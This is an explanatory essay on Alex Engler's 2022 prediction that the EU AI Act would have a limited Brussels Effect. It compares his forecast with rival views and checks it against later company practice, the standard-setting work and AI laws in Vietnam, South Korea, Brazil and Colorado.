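# Alex Engler's 2022 prediction of a limited Brussels Effect for the EU AI Act

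## What did Engler predict in June 2022, and why?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Long before lawmakers agreed on a text, many of them expected the Act to become a model for the world through the "Brussels Effect". This is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the EU's power to set rules that become worldwide standards because companies want access to its market. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, disputed this expectation on 8 June 2022 in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Engler thought the Act would change some products and online platforms around the world, but that the EU would not set the world's rules for AI.

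### The claim Engler was answering

In mid-2022 the Act was still a draft. The Commission's proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, it required risk management, documentation, logging and human oversight, among other things. It also required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot. It imposed no new duties on most other AI. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

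National governments were still rewriting this text in the Council. The Council of the EU (2022) reported that the French presidency had finished a first compromise version and planned a second, partial one for June. In Parliament, two committees debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June, according to Agence Europe. The institutions had not yet agreed on a definition of AI. Engler still judged the proposal stable enough to analyse.

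European politicians had presented the law as a bid for world leadership from the start. In *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), the European Commission's press release on the proposal, Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager said the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms" and would stay competitive. A month before Engler's report, the European Parliament voted 495 to 34 for its *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), which urged the EU to set global standards and agree on its framework quickly. Axel Voss, who steered the text through Parliament, warned in the debate that Europeans would become "digital colonies" if they lost the lead, as quoted in Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022).

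The argument for hurrying was economic. When the EU regulates first, its companies adapt first, which gives them an advantage over foreign rivals if the rest of the world then adopts the European approach. Engler pointed out that this advantage depends on the rules spreading, which the Brookings report called "uncertain, if not unlikely". He also cited work from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, arguing that other countries were building up their own capacity to regulate digital markets and could erode Europe's lead. But his main argument was based on how particular businesses would respond to particular duties.

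### What counts as a Brussels Effect

Engler used the term "Brussels Effect" for cases where the EU sets a rule unilaterally and the rule becomes a worldwide standard because of the appeal of the EU's market of 450 million consumers. This definition is narrower than EU influence abroad.

The Brussels Effect can happen in two ways. A *de facto* effect occurs when companies follow EU rules outside the EU even though no law there requires it, usually because one process is simpler to run than two. Engler gave the example of data privacy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and an older privacy directive require websites to ask Europeans for consent before processing personal data or setting cookies, and many of the world's websites began to ask everyone. A *de jure* effect occurs when other countries pass laws that align with the EU's. Engler thought the *de facto* effect partly causes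 the *de jure* effect, because multinationals that have standardised on the EU's rules lobby against foreign laws that would conflict with them.

The GDPR had set a strong precedent for the Brussels Effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cited a count in which 58% of popular websites gave US users the right both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. It also noted that six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had already adopted rules similar to the GDPR.

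The Act's direct legal force over foreign firms, its *extraterritorial application*, is separate from both effects. A company in Texas whose software ranks applicants for a job in Munich has to comply because the Act binds it. The company extends the rule abroad by choice only if it runs the same checks on applicants in Dallas. Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, treated this legal reach as one of four channels that people lump together as "the Brussels effect". The others are emulation by foreign legislatures, voluntary adoption by companies, and the EU's success in getting its standards into international agreements and technical norms. Greenleaf also attributed the GDPR's influence on foreign law to legislatures copying it rather than to company practice, so Engler's explanation that company practice led to foreign statutes is only one account of what happened with privacy.

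For the de facto effect, Siegmann and Anderljung wrote down the choice that a company faces. A firm that stays in the EU has already paid the fixed cost of complying there. It will sell the same version elsewhere if

R₁ − C₁ > R₂ − C₂ − D

Here R₁ is the revenue outside the EU from the EU-compliant version, and C₁ is the additional cost of following the EU's rules there. R₂ and C₂ are the revenue and compliance costs of a separate version, and D is the cost of differentiation, meaning the cost of maintaining two versions. Crum (2025) explained in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that Bradford uses the term "non-divisibility" for products that a company cannot split, or can split only at disproportionate cost. Engler used no formula, but his argument for each sector depends on the same quantities, especially D.

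### The argument, sector by sector

Engler expected the widest effect in goods that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, lifts and industrial machinery. Before selling these goods, manufacturers show that they meet the law through a procedure called a conformity assessment. The Act would add to this procedure by requiring manufacturers to document, assess and monitor the AI component separately, where previously they might have tested only the product as a whole.

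Factories make these goods in long standardised runs, which Engler illustrated with a conveyor belt. Making a second version for other markets would require a second belt with its own testing and safety processes, which would raise the price. Engler therefore expected many foreign manufacturers to adopt the EU's rules for everything they make, and then to press their own governments to keep domestic law consistent with Europe's.

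Engler expected a Brussels Effect for AI in products. The EU could insist that rules exist, he argued, but it "will not be alone in setting them". Exporters already established in Europe, such as US makers of medical devices, Japanese makers of robotic arms and Chinese carmakers, would try to shape the rules before they were settled, to protect their market share. They could do this because the Act left most of the technical detail to European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, which have worked closely with their international counterparts, ISO and IEC, for decades. Foreign governments would also try to influence the standards. The United States and the EU had a working group on technology standards in the Trade and Technology Council, and both the US and Chinese governments had begun to treat standard-setting as a form of competition.

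All of this concerns who writes the rules, and none of it gives a manufacturer a reason to make separate versions of a product. For products, Engler was therefore predicting a large change in the world's factories, with Brussels due only a small share of the credit. The forecast also covered more than the proposal did. Engler listed aircraft and cars among the affected goods, but Siegmann and Anderljung noted that the Act itself imposed no new requirements on producers in those sectors. It only told the EU to take the high-risk duties into account when it next wrote rules for them.

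Engler called high-risk AI used in hiring, managing workers, education, credit and similar decisions "human services". Governments also use such systems, but Engler thought the Act would at most inspire other countries in how they handle government use. He expected its effect abroad on private companies' systems to depend on how closely each system was tied to a platform that operates across borders.

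LinkedIn is at one end of the range because its algorithms, which place job advertisements and recommend candidates, learn from a single network of users, and the company cannot easily treat the European part separately. Changes to the models and the accompanying paperwork would affect nearly the whole site. A second country with conflicting rules would be a serious nuisance for LinkedIn, which might have to record everything twice, balance different measures of bias, or even make the site work differently in different places. Engler expected LinkedIn and its owner, Microsoft, to fight any such law, making it less likely to pass.

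Firms that build hiring software for employers are at the other end. They typically train a separate model for each job opening, on that employer's data, in the local language and under local hiring law. Where a vendor already maintains dozens of versions, D is close to zero even without the Act. Engler expected such a vendor to meet the Act in full for its European models and to adopt only some of its requirements elsewhere. It might keep logs everywhere, since a logging tool costs little to reuse. Human oversight and active quality management cost money for every model, and many companies would not pay for them where no regulator could check. Engler reached the same conclusion about educational software that schools in different places run independently. In Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, a short summary of the report, Engler made the general point that "code is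 far more flexible than industrial processes".

Much commercial software falls in between, and Engler did not claim to know how the Act would affect it. For example, a multinational with some staff in Europe may use one system to manage all its employees. The vendor might make the whole system comply with the Act so that clients could use it anywhere, or it might charge more for the European version.

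Engler expected websites to tell all visitors, not only Europeans, when a chatbot is an AI system. Engler reasoned that adding a line to say so costs almost nothing, so no company would build a second chatbot for Europeans or shut them out to avoid it. Phone apps could turn out differently, because companies often release them country by country already and might leave the versions outside Europe unchanged. Engler was not consistent about apps, predicting disclosure on "most websites and apps" worldwide in the opening summary of the Brookings report and making the exception only in the later discussion. Either way, Engler considered the change minor, though perhaps one of the Act's more visible effects abroad.

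The bans got a single clause: they would "mostly be restricted to the EU".

### Six predictions, and a problem of definition

Engler did not number the predictions. In a form that later events can test, they come to this:

1. Makers of regulated products will change them worldwide to meet the Act, under rules that foreign companies, standards bodies and governments help to write.
2. Global platforms that contain high-risk AI will comply everywhere.
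3. Vendors of localised software will comply mainly in the EU.
4. Companies will disclose chatbots on their websites to visitors everywhere.
5. The bans will stay mostly in the EU.
6. The Act will shape foreign legislation only moderately.

Although the title calls the effect "limited," three of Engler's six predictions are that companies will apply the Act's rules abroad. Much of his forecast would be wrong if the Act had no effect on products, platforms or chatbots outside Europe.

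The prediction about foreign legislation is the hardest to test, because "moderately" has no threshold and it is unclear which foreign laws count. In the first footnote, Engler set aside the "normative power" of EU rules, meaning their influence as an example, to focus on "more tangible changes in law and business incentives". A parliament that copies the Act because its members admire it may therefore not count against the forecast. But a copied statute is also a tangible change in law. In the report's conclusion, Engler accepted that the Act might inspire other countries to regulate the same high-risk uses, but the sentence meant to distinguish this from the Brussels Effect is garbled. Read literally, it classes inspiration as coercion. Engler probably meant that inspiration is voluntary and falls outside the forecast.

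The prediction can hardly fail on a reading that counts only laws companies lobbied for. Siegmann and Anderljung knew of just one EU measure, a voluntary environmental management scheme, that had been shown to lead from company practice to foreign law in this way. A fair test has to look at copied laws too, and state on which reading the prediction holds.

Engler acknowledged that the forecast could be wrong, writing that predicting how companies will respond to a law is "rife with potential for miscalculation" and that unintended consequences were certain. The advice to the EU required less confidence than the forecast. Engler saw good reasons to pass the Act, including fighting fraud and reducing discrimination, and thought lawmakers should move fast if they considered those harms urgent, but not to set a global standard that might never come. Engler also thought the EU would gain more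 by inviting other democracies to comment than by announcing a race, where it might end up "truly alone at the finish line".

### The rival forecast

In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung published a forecast that differed from Engler's, at least in its headline finding. They tentatively concluded that both de facto and de jure effects were likely for parts of the Act. Reviewing the debate three years later, Crum called them "particularly confident" and placed Engler between them and more sceptical authors.

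Their table of likelihoods shows that their views were closer to Engler's than they first appear. They rated a de facto effect likely for products already under safety rules, provided that the Act's requirements were new, and they singled out medical devices. For worker management, including hiring, they wrote "plausibly", depending on how regional the industry was and whether buyers saw compliance as a mark of quality. For platforms such as LinkedIn, they cited and adopted Engler's argument. They thought credit scoring, education and government uses would probably see no effect, because local firms and agencies dominate them. They also expected little effect from the bans, since a company cannot export a compliant version of something the EU forbids. But if the ban on manipulative techniques turned out to cover the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, companies might redesign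 those algorithms for everyone.

They said in a footnote that they were less confident than Engler about chatbots. Adding the notice costs little, but so does showing it only to visitors with a European internet address. With D and C₁ both near zero, the decision depends on revenue, and companies would disclose worldwide only if customers elsewhere came to value disclosure or resented a double standard. They rated the effect "likely for some" in their table but called it "very weak" in their text, so they were not entirely settled either. They added that a 2018 California law already required some bots to identify themselves. If disclosure did spread, that law might be partly responsible.

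Engler's sector arguments are almost entirely about cost. Siegmann and Anderljung also gave weight to R₁, because if EU compliance became a recognised sign of trustworthy AI, a company could earn more abroad by offering the compliant version, even where a second version would be cheap to make. This could extend the Act's influence to the localised software that Engler expected it not to reach.

Engler and Siegmann and Anderljung differed more over foreign law, mostly because they defined "Brussels Effect" differently. Siegmann and Anderljung used the term for any spread of EU regulation, whether or not market forces drove it. They included laws that other countries copied out of admiration, but not similar laws that those countries had arrived at independently. Under this wider definition, they thought the Act's requirements for high-risk systems might become a model for other countries,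 and that this could plausibly be the Act's most important effect. They thought US states such as California were much more likely to adopt them than the federal government was.

Engler and Anderljung discussed this on 9 November 2022 in *Policy Debate* (2022), an online event hosted by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. Anderljung wondered early on whether they agreed on everything and merely "disagree about how to summarize our views". Medical devices were one example. Both expected manufacturers to build one product for the world, which Anderljung called a de facto effect. Engler answered that the United States makes more medical technology than any other country and sells more of it to the EU than to any other export market. Its companies had already adapted to a much bigger overhaul of Europe's device rules, partly by meeting the standards and partly by influencing them.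 Engler said that how far this still counted as a Brussels Effect was "a definitional issue". They also held similar views on Uber's system for assigning rides. Both thought the Act would apply to the whole system if the company ran one algorithm everywhere, and probably not if it ran many, but neither knew which was the case.

They also both advised the EU not to rush. Anderljung thought even a government set on global influence could take its time, since no other jurisdiction was about to produce a comparable law, especially not the United States. More would depend on how standards bodies interpreted requirements like "representative" and "accurate". Engler did not want bodies dominated by private companies to make those decisions for hiring, education or finance. They disagreed most sharply that evening over a newer question, whether the Act should cover foundation models, the large general-purpose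 systems that other companies build on.

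## Have companies carried the Act's rules outside the EU?

Engler's predictions about regulated products, global platforms and localised software all concern the Act's high-risk duties, which do not apply yet. The first were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force and postponed them. Lawmakers said they did this mainly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies that would check compliance. They argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs without good reason.

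| Duty | Applies from | Prediction it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that a chatbot is an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Companies will disclose chatbots worldwide |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market | None directly, since lawmakers added this duty after Engler wrote |
| High-risk duties for human services | 2 December 2027 | Platforms will comply everywhere, vendors of localised software mainly in the EU |
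| High-risk duties for regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Manufacturers will change products worldwide |

Early compliance by companies outside Europe would support Engler, but a lack of it would be only weak evidence against him while the law requires nothing even inside Europe. In 2025 Crum thought it was too soon to test whether the Act had set a world standard, and the delay has since postponed that test further for most of the Act.

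### Products: the rules are still moving

The Omnibus also changed which rules machinery manufacturers will face, by moving machinery from the first to the second of the Act's two lists of EU product-safety laws. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under the first list, such as medical devices and lifts, alongside the sector's own law. For products under the second, such as cars and aircraft, the EU only takes those duties into account when it writes the sector's own rules.

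This affects one of Engler's main examples, since industrial machinery includes the Japanese robotic arms in the Brookings report. The duties should survive the move, because the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, including quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary on the amendments, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. A maker of robotic arms may therefore still face the choice Engler described, at about the same time but under a different law. If it then changes its factories worldwide, Engler will have predicted the behaviour correctly, though the machinery law will have caused it rather than the AI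 Act.

For products that stay on the first list, the Commission can now switch off particular high-risk duties where the sector's own law already protects people at least as well. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's client briefing, names medical devices, lifts and toys as sectors that could benefit. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to say which duties it will limit, for which systems and on what conditions.

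Medical devices illustrate how this affects the forecast. If an American company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, the high-risk duties will cover it if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude features that only assist the user or speed up the work, unless their failure would endanger someone's health. The duties would still cover the stroke detector, but probably not a tool that schedules scans.

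The company cannot yet know its duties under the AI Act, because the Commission may decide that device law already covers some of them. Such a decision would make a single worldwide version cheaper by reducing the extra work to repeat outside Europe, but it would also leave fewer of the Act's own requirements to apply there. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect in products only where the Act's requirements were new, and the Commission would limit only duties that it considers largely covered by existing law.

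The delay is longer for existing models, because if the company has lawfully sold even one unit of a model in the EU before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Devices built to the old rules could stay on sale in Europe well after August 2028, and the company would have no reason to alter the same devices elsewhere. The worldwide change that Engler predicted should appear first in new models. Even then it will be hard to attribute to the Act because, as Engler said in the November 2022 debate with Anderljung, American device makers had already adapted to a larger overhaul of Europe's device rules.

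### Who is writing the standards?

For products, Engler also predicted that foreign companies, standards bodies and governments would help write the rules. Part of this can already be checked, because the drafting is under way.

CEN and CENELEC draft the Act's technical standards, called harmonised standards, in a joint committee known as JTC 21. The European Commission reviews whether a finished standard reflects the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, the standard has legal force, and regulators presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers.

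The work has run more than a year behind schedule. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026, according to a Council of the EU timeline. By October 2025 the new deadline was also at risk. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced "exceptional" measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts.

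The first standard came out in the summer of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements for a quality management system, meaning the procedures a provider of AI systems uses to make sure it follows the Act. The standard applies to every sector. According to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, the Commission announced on 19 October that the Official Journal had published the standard's reference. Other standards will take longer. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment only in May 2026, and its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, lists publication for January 2027.

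The formal procedure is more European than Engler's account suggests. Smith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter on the draft, that the countries taking part in CEN had twelve weeks to comment and vote, from October 2025 to January 2026. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations could also comment, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Equinet, a network of European equality bodies. The committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 drew around 200 registrations, according to the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025).

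None of this rules out foreign influence. Multinationals can send staff to the committee through national standards bodies. A list of who may vote does not show whose wording ended up in the text, and outsiders have trouble finding out. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

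The international bodies ISO and IEC already had a standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a German data-protection site's guide, treats it and the European standard EN 18286 as separate documents, so Europe did not simply adopt the international text for this purpose. One reason may be the European standard's purpose. Smith stressed that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act, which is a product-safety law. The separate standard is some evidence against Engler's picture of rules shared from the start, although it could still borrow heavily from the international one. A company that wanted one system for the whole world would also have to reconcile the two standards.

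### Platforms and hiring software

LinkedIn has until December 2027 to make its high-risk algorithms comply with the Act, so nobody yet knows whether it will do so worldwide. It is easier to examine the prediction's premise that the company cannot easily divide its network by region.

When LinkedIn began training generative AI on its members' data by default in 2024, it left out members in the European Economic Area until November 2025, probably because of privacy law. These models write text, while Engler had in mind models that rank candidates and place job advertisements. The example shows that LinkedIn can keep Europeans' data out of a model, but not that it could run a separate ranking system for Europe without making the service worse.

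Other platforms have also treated Europe separately. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, says that after the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 some American firms redesigned only their European services or made special versions for Europe. The article names no companies, and it argues that the AI Act may spread further because separate systems for governing AI would be complex and risky to run. But if its account of the earlier law is right, differentiation costs platforms less than Engler assumed, at least for features that a company can switch on or off by country.

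Vendors of hiring software have the same deadline. The Omnibus made compliance somewhat cheaper for small and medium-sized vendors, which may file simplified technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. This slightly strengthens the case for using the same paperwork everywhere. The Omnibus does little to reduce the cost of human oversight, which Engler expected not to spread beyond Europe.

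From 2 December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk systems, including some of these vendors' customers, must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft template for these assessments. A vendor that wanted to offer the same support worldwide therefore could not yet know exactly what its European clients would need.

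### Chatbots, watermarks and a new ban

The chatbot prediction has been testable since August 2026. The best test would compare what visitors in Europe and elsewhere saw on the same websites before and after that date. Notices appearing everywhere at once would support Engler's argument that nobody would bother to build two versions, while notices appearing only for visitors with European internet addresses would support Siegmann and Anderljung's doubts. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether the prediction has held. A notice on one American website proves little, because it could be there to comply with California's older law on bots.

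The time has been even shorter for marking AI-generated content, because providers whose systems were already on the market, including those behind most of the well-known image and text generators, had until 2 December 2026 to comply. It is also harder than with chatbots to tell whether the EU's law is the cause. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, notes that China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in the metadata since September 2025. A company that sells in both markets and marks everything it generates could be following either law, or doing so because it is easier than tracking which content needs marking.

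It is also hard to tell whether companies that mark AI-generated images outside the EU do so by choice or because the Act requires it. Unlike a chatbot notice, a generated image can be shared across borders. The Act applies to providers outside the EU if their systems' output is used in the EU, and a provider in California cannot know whether a picture made for a customer in Ohio will end up in a German newspaper. It may decide to mark every picture to be safe. Much of that marking would result from the Act's extraterritorial application, even though it would look like a Brussels Effect.

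The Omnibus also added a ban that could spread further than the ones Engler considered. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The earlier bans left companies with no compliant version to sell elsewhere. Under the new ban, providers may still sell a general image generator in the EU that users could misuse in this way, as long as it has adequate safeguards, so they have a compliant version they could also sell elsewhere.

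The Omnibus lists some of the possible safeguards. A provider can filter prompts and outputs, which it could do for European users only. It can also clean the training data or train the model to refuse, but these change the model itself, so the provider would need a second model to offer a less restricted product elsewhere. It would also have reasons unrelated to EU law to prevent such images, including its reputation and other countries' criminal law.

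### The companies that cite the Act

The most direct evidence on company practice comes from a study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO of what 2,972 large companies in eleven sectors disclosed about their use of AI. Hajdari's Euronews article, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reported that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU. The Foundation described this as a Brussels Effect that was "not yet broad-based" but visible.

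The figure is a share of a share of a share. About 13% of the companies, or some 386, said that they followed a formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53% cited the Act, which makes about 205. And 47% of those comes to roughly 96 companies outside the EU, or 3% of the sample. American companies are the largest national group among them, at 35%, which is about 34 companies. (One page of the study puts the share with a framework at 28.7%, but the text beside it says that nearly nine in ten companies have none, which fits 13%.)

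The "nearly half" figure also depends heavily on the make-up of the sample. Only 676 of the companies are in Europe outside the United Kingdom, and some of those are Swiss or Norwegian. At least 16% of the EU companies must therefore have cited the Act, compared with at most about 4% of all the others. Companies outside the EU do mention the law, but EU companies are around four times as likely to do so.

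A mention also doesn't show that a company complies. The Foundation used a language model to read annual reports, policies and web pages, and to record only what they stated explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. This is a reasonable way to find out what companies say in public, but it cannot show whether a company changed any AI system, and it misses companies that comply without announcing it. The Brussels Times article, which uses the same data to argue for a revived Brussels Effect, concedes that mentions in company policies are not the real test.

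Many of the 96 companies may have been legally required to follow the Act. Hajdari's article opens by saying that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that the Act also binds companies outside the EU. The later statement is correct for any company whose AI is used in the EU, wherever its head office is. *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), a critical piece for a Washington think tank, bases its complaint on this reach. According to Hajdari, the American companies that cite the Act are mainly technology and healthcare firms with a significant presence in the EU market, so the Act probably binds a good number of them. They would be evidence of a de facto effect only if they also applied the Act's rules to systems it does not cover, and the headline figure does not separate those systems from the rest.

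Hajdari also says the rules for high-risk systems become binding in August 2026, a date the Omnibus has since replaced. Any steps these companies had taken on such systems came before the law required them.

Companies outside the EU that cited the Act did better than EU companies at having an AI strategy, overseeing AI at board level and being open about data, but costlier measures were less common. Only 12.4% of all companies in the study had a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems, and even among those most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights. This resembles the split Engler expected between cheap and expensive requirements. But the 12.4% includes European companies, so it mostly reflects how few companies anywhere had taken on this work before the deadline.

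## Have other governments copied the Act?

Few governments have copied the AI Act as a whole, but several have borrowed parts of it. Vietnam's law is the closest copy among the major laws in force. South Korea's law uses similar categories but has much smaller penalties. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with risk levels like the EU's, but the lower house had not approved it by the country's October 2026 election. Colorado repealed its 2024 law on high-risk AI before it took effect.

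| | EU AI Act | Vietnam | South Korea | Brazil (bill) | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Banned, high-risk, transparency duties only, all other | High, medium, low | High-impact, with separate duties for generative AI and the largest models | Excessive, high, medium, low | 2024 law: high-risk. 2026 law: tools that influence "consequential decisions" |
| Bans | Yes, including social scoring | Yes, including harmful manipulation | None | Yes, including crime prediction | None |
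| Checks before sale or use | Conformity assessment of high-risk systems, usually by the provider | Conformity assessment of high-risk systems, by the provider or an outside body | Company documents whether its system is high-impact | Not settled | 2024 law: impact assessments. 2026 law: none |
| Labelling of AI content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not settled | None |
| Largest fine | 7% of worldwide turnover | Left to government decrees | 30 million won (about €21,000) | Not settled | Depends on state consumer-protection law |
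| Status in December 2026 | In force, high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | In force since 1 March 2026 | In force since 22 January 2026, most fines deferred | Passed the Senate in 2024, no sign of a vote in the Chamber | 2026 law due to apply from 1 January 2027 |

### Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly passed Law 134/2025 on 10 December 2025. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a law firm's briefing, describes many of the law's concepts as "lifted" from the EU's Act. The government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), supports this. Like the EU's Act, the law separates "providers", who offer a system under their own name, from "deployers", who use it in their work. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documents and logs, and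 make sure people can oversee the system and step in.

These systems also need a conformity assessment before use. The prime minister will list the types that an outside body must certify, and providers may assess the rest themselves. The middle tier covers systems that could mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. The EU imposes only transparency duties on roughly the same group.

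Vietnam's law defines an AI system in almost the same words as the EU Act, but Vietnam could have taken the definition from elsewhere. Almada and Radu (2024) noted in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the EU's own definition followed a growing international consensus.

Vietnam also added many provisions of its own. Providers must notify the science ministry of medium-risk systems as well as high-risk ones. Unlike the AI Act, Vietnam's law generally requires the deployer to pay compensation if a high-risk system harms someone even though everyone followed the rules. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the provider. Other chapters are industrial policy: a national AI fund, support for Vietnamese-language models, and a requirement to run important applications in essential sectors on national infrastructure. In *Vietnam's AI law now in force*, Aw, Pham and O'Leary saw the EU's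 "conceptual influence" alongside domestic priorities such as data sovereignty.

The law leaves the size of fines and much of the detail to government decrees, so it is hard to say how strict it will be. Systems already in use on 1 March 2026 have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. Even the later deadline, September 2027, comes before the EU's first high-risk duties apply.

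### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed by parliament in December 2024, covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy, healthcare, transport, hiring and lending. Its main duties also resemble the EU's: risk management, explanations, user protection, human supervision and documentation. In a guide to the law, Eichen described it as part of an international shift towards risk-based regulation that began with the EU and Colorado.

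Korea's high-impact category is easier to stay out of than the EU's high-risk category. It covers only systems that are used in a listed field and could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. Under the government's non-binding guidelines, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority actually reviews its output and makes the final decision. An employer whose recruiters read every application ranked by the software may therefore fall outside the rules. In the EU, human oversight alone does not take hiring software out of the high-risk category.

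Korea's penalties are also much lower. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Washington think tank CEPA, contrasted Korea's cap of 30 million won with the EU's maximum of 7% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum would be €700 million, against about €21,000 in Korea. Korea's law also doesn't ban any uses of AI or require outside audits.

The Korean government will generally not impose even these fines for at least the first year, unless there is serious harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. This US government guide for exporters calls the law "distinct from the more prescriptive EU model".

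Korea does make it slightly cheaper for companies to use one compliance process there and in the EU. Businesses with high-impact systems must make an effort to assess their effect on fundamental rights, and they may reuse an assessment they have done for the EU. But Eichen warned that a compliance programme designed for the EU will not be enough in Korea, partly because Korea divides the duties differently between the companies that develop AI and those that use it to provide services.

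### Brazil and Colorado

Unlike Korea's law, Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 includes bans. Vilela reported that the version the Senate passed has four levels of risk. The bill would prohibit systems in the top level, "excessive", which covers those that predict crimes or that select and attack targets without human intervention.

The Senate approved the bill unanimously on 10 December 2024, but it then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, and the deputy responsible for the bill had agreed to hold a vote on 27 May 2026, according to *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a briefing by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire. They missed the date because of political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the coming elections. In June, Motta said deputies were still drafting the text and had to talk to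 the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July the vote had been postponed until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

The bill was still in the Chamber on 1 October, shortly before the elections, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Nothing indicates that deputies have voted on it since. On 2 December Motta announced a push to speed up voting. Jornal de Brasília's *Hugo Motta anuncia esforço para acelerar votações na Câmara* (2026) predicted that this would help bills on the budget and on big technology companies.

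Meanwhile, Brazilian regulators have begun writing rules for their own sectors. The Federal Council of Medicine, for example, has barred AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients since August 2026. If the bill passes, it will have to accommodate these rules.

Colorado got further than Brazil but later replaced its law with a narrower one. The original 2024 law was the first comprehensive AI statute in any US state, and it required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to guard against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it while warning of a "complex compliance regime", and set up a group to revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, another law firm's briefing, attributes the repeal partly to extensive industry pushback and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI. The state's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement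 during the case. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed the replacement, which both houses had passed by overwhelming majorities.

Like the EU Act, Colorado's new law covers software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, lending, insurance, healthcare and government services. These are largely the fields that Engler called human services. An employer must let job applicants find out beforehand that it uses such software. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can also correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a person to reconsider the decision. But the employer no longer has to run a risk-management programme or assess the software's impact in advance, which were the duties that most resembled the EU's.

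### Lighter rules elsewhere

Bologa surveyed other countries before Vietnam passed its law and found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the EU's. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lawmakers had worked on since 2022, has lapsed. Peru had two AI laws that resembled the EU's and another seventeen bills, but analysts doubted that it had the regulators to enforce them.

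Bologa found that most other advanced economies preferred lighter rules. The United Kingdom relied on guidance for each sector, Japan on voluntary frameworks, and Australia and New Zealand on existing consumer and data laws. Switzerland rejected the EU's approach and chose to amend existing laws to carry out the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

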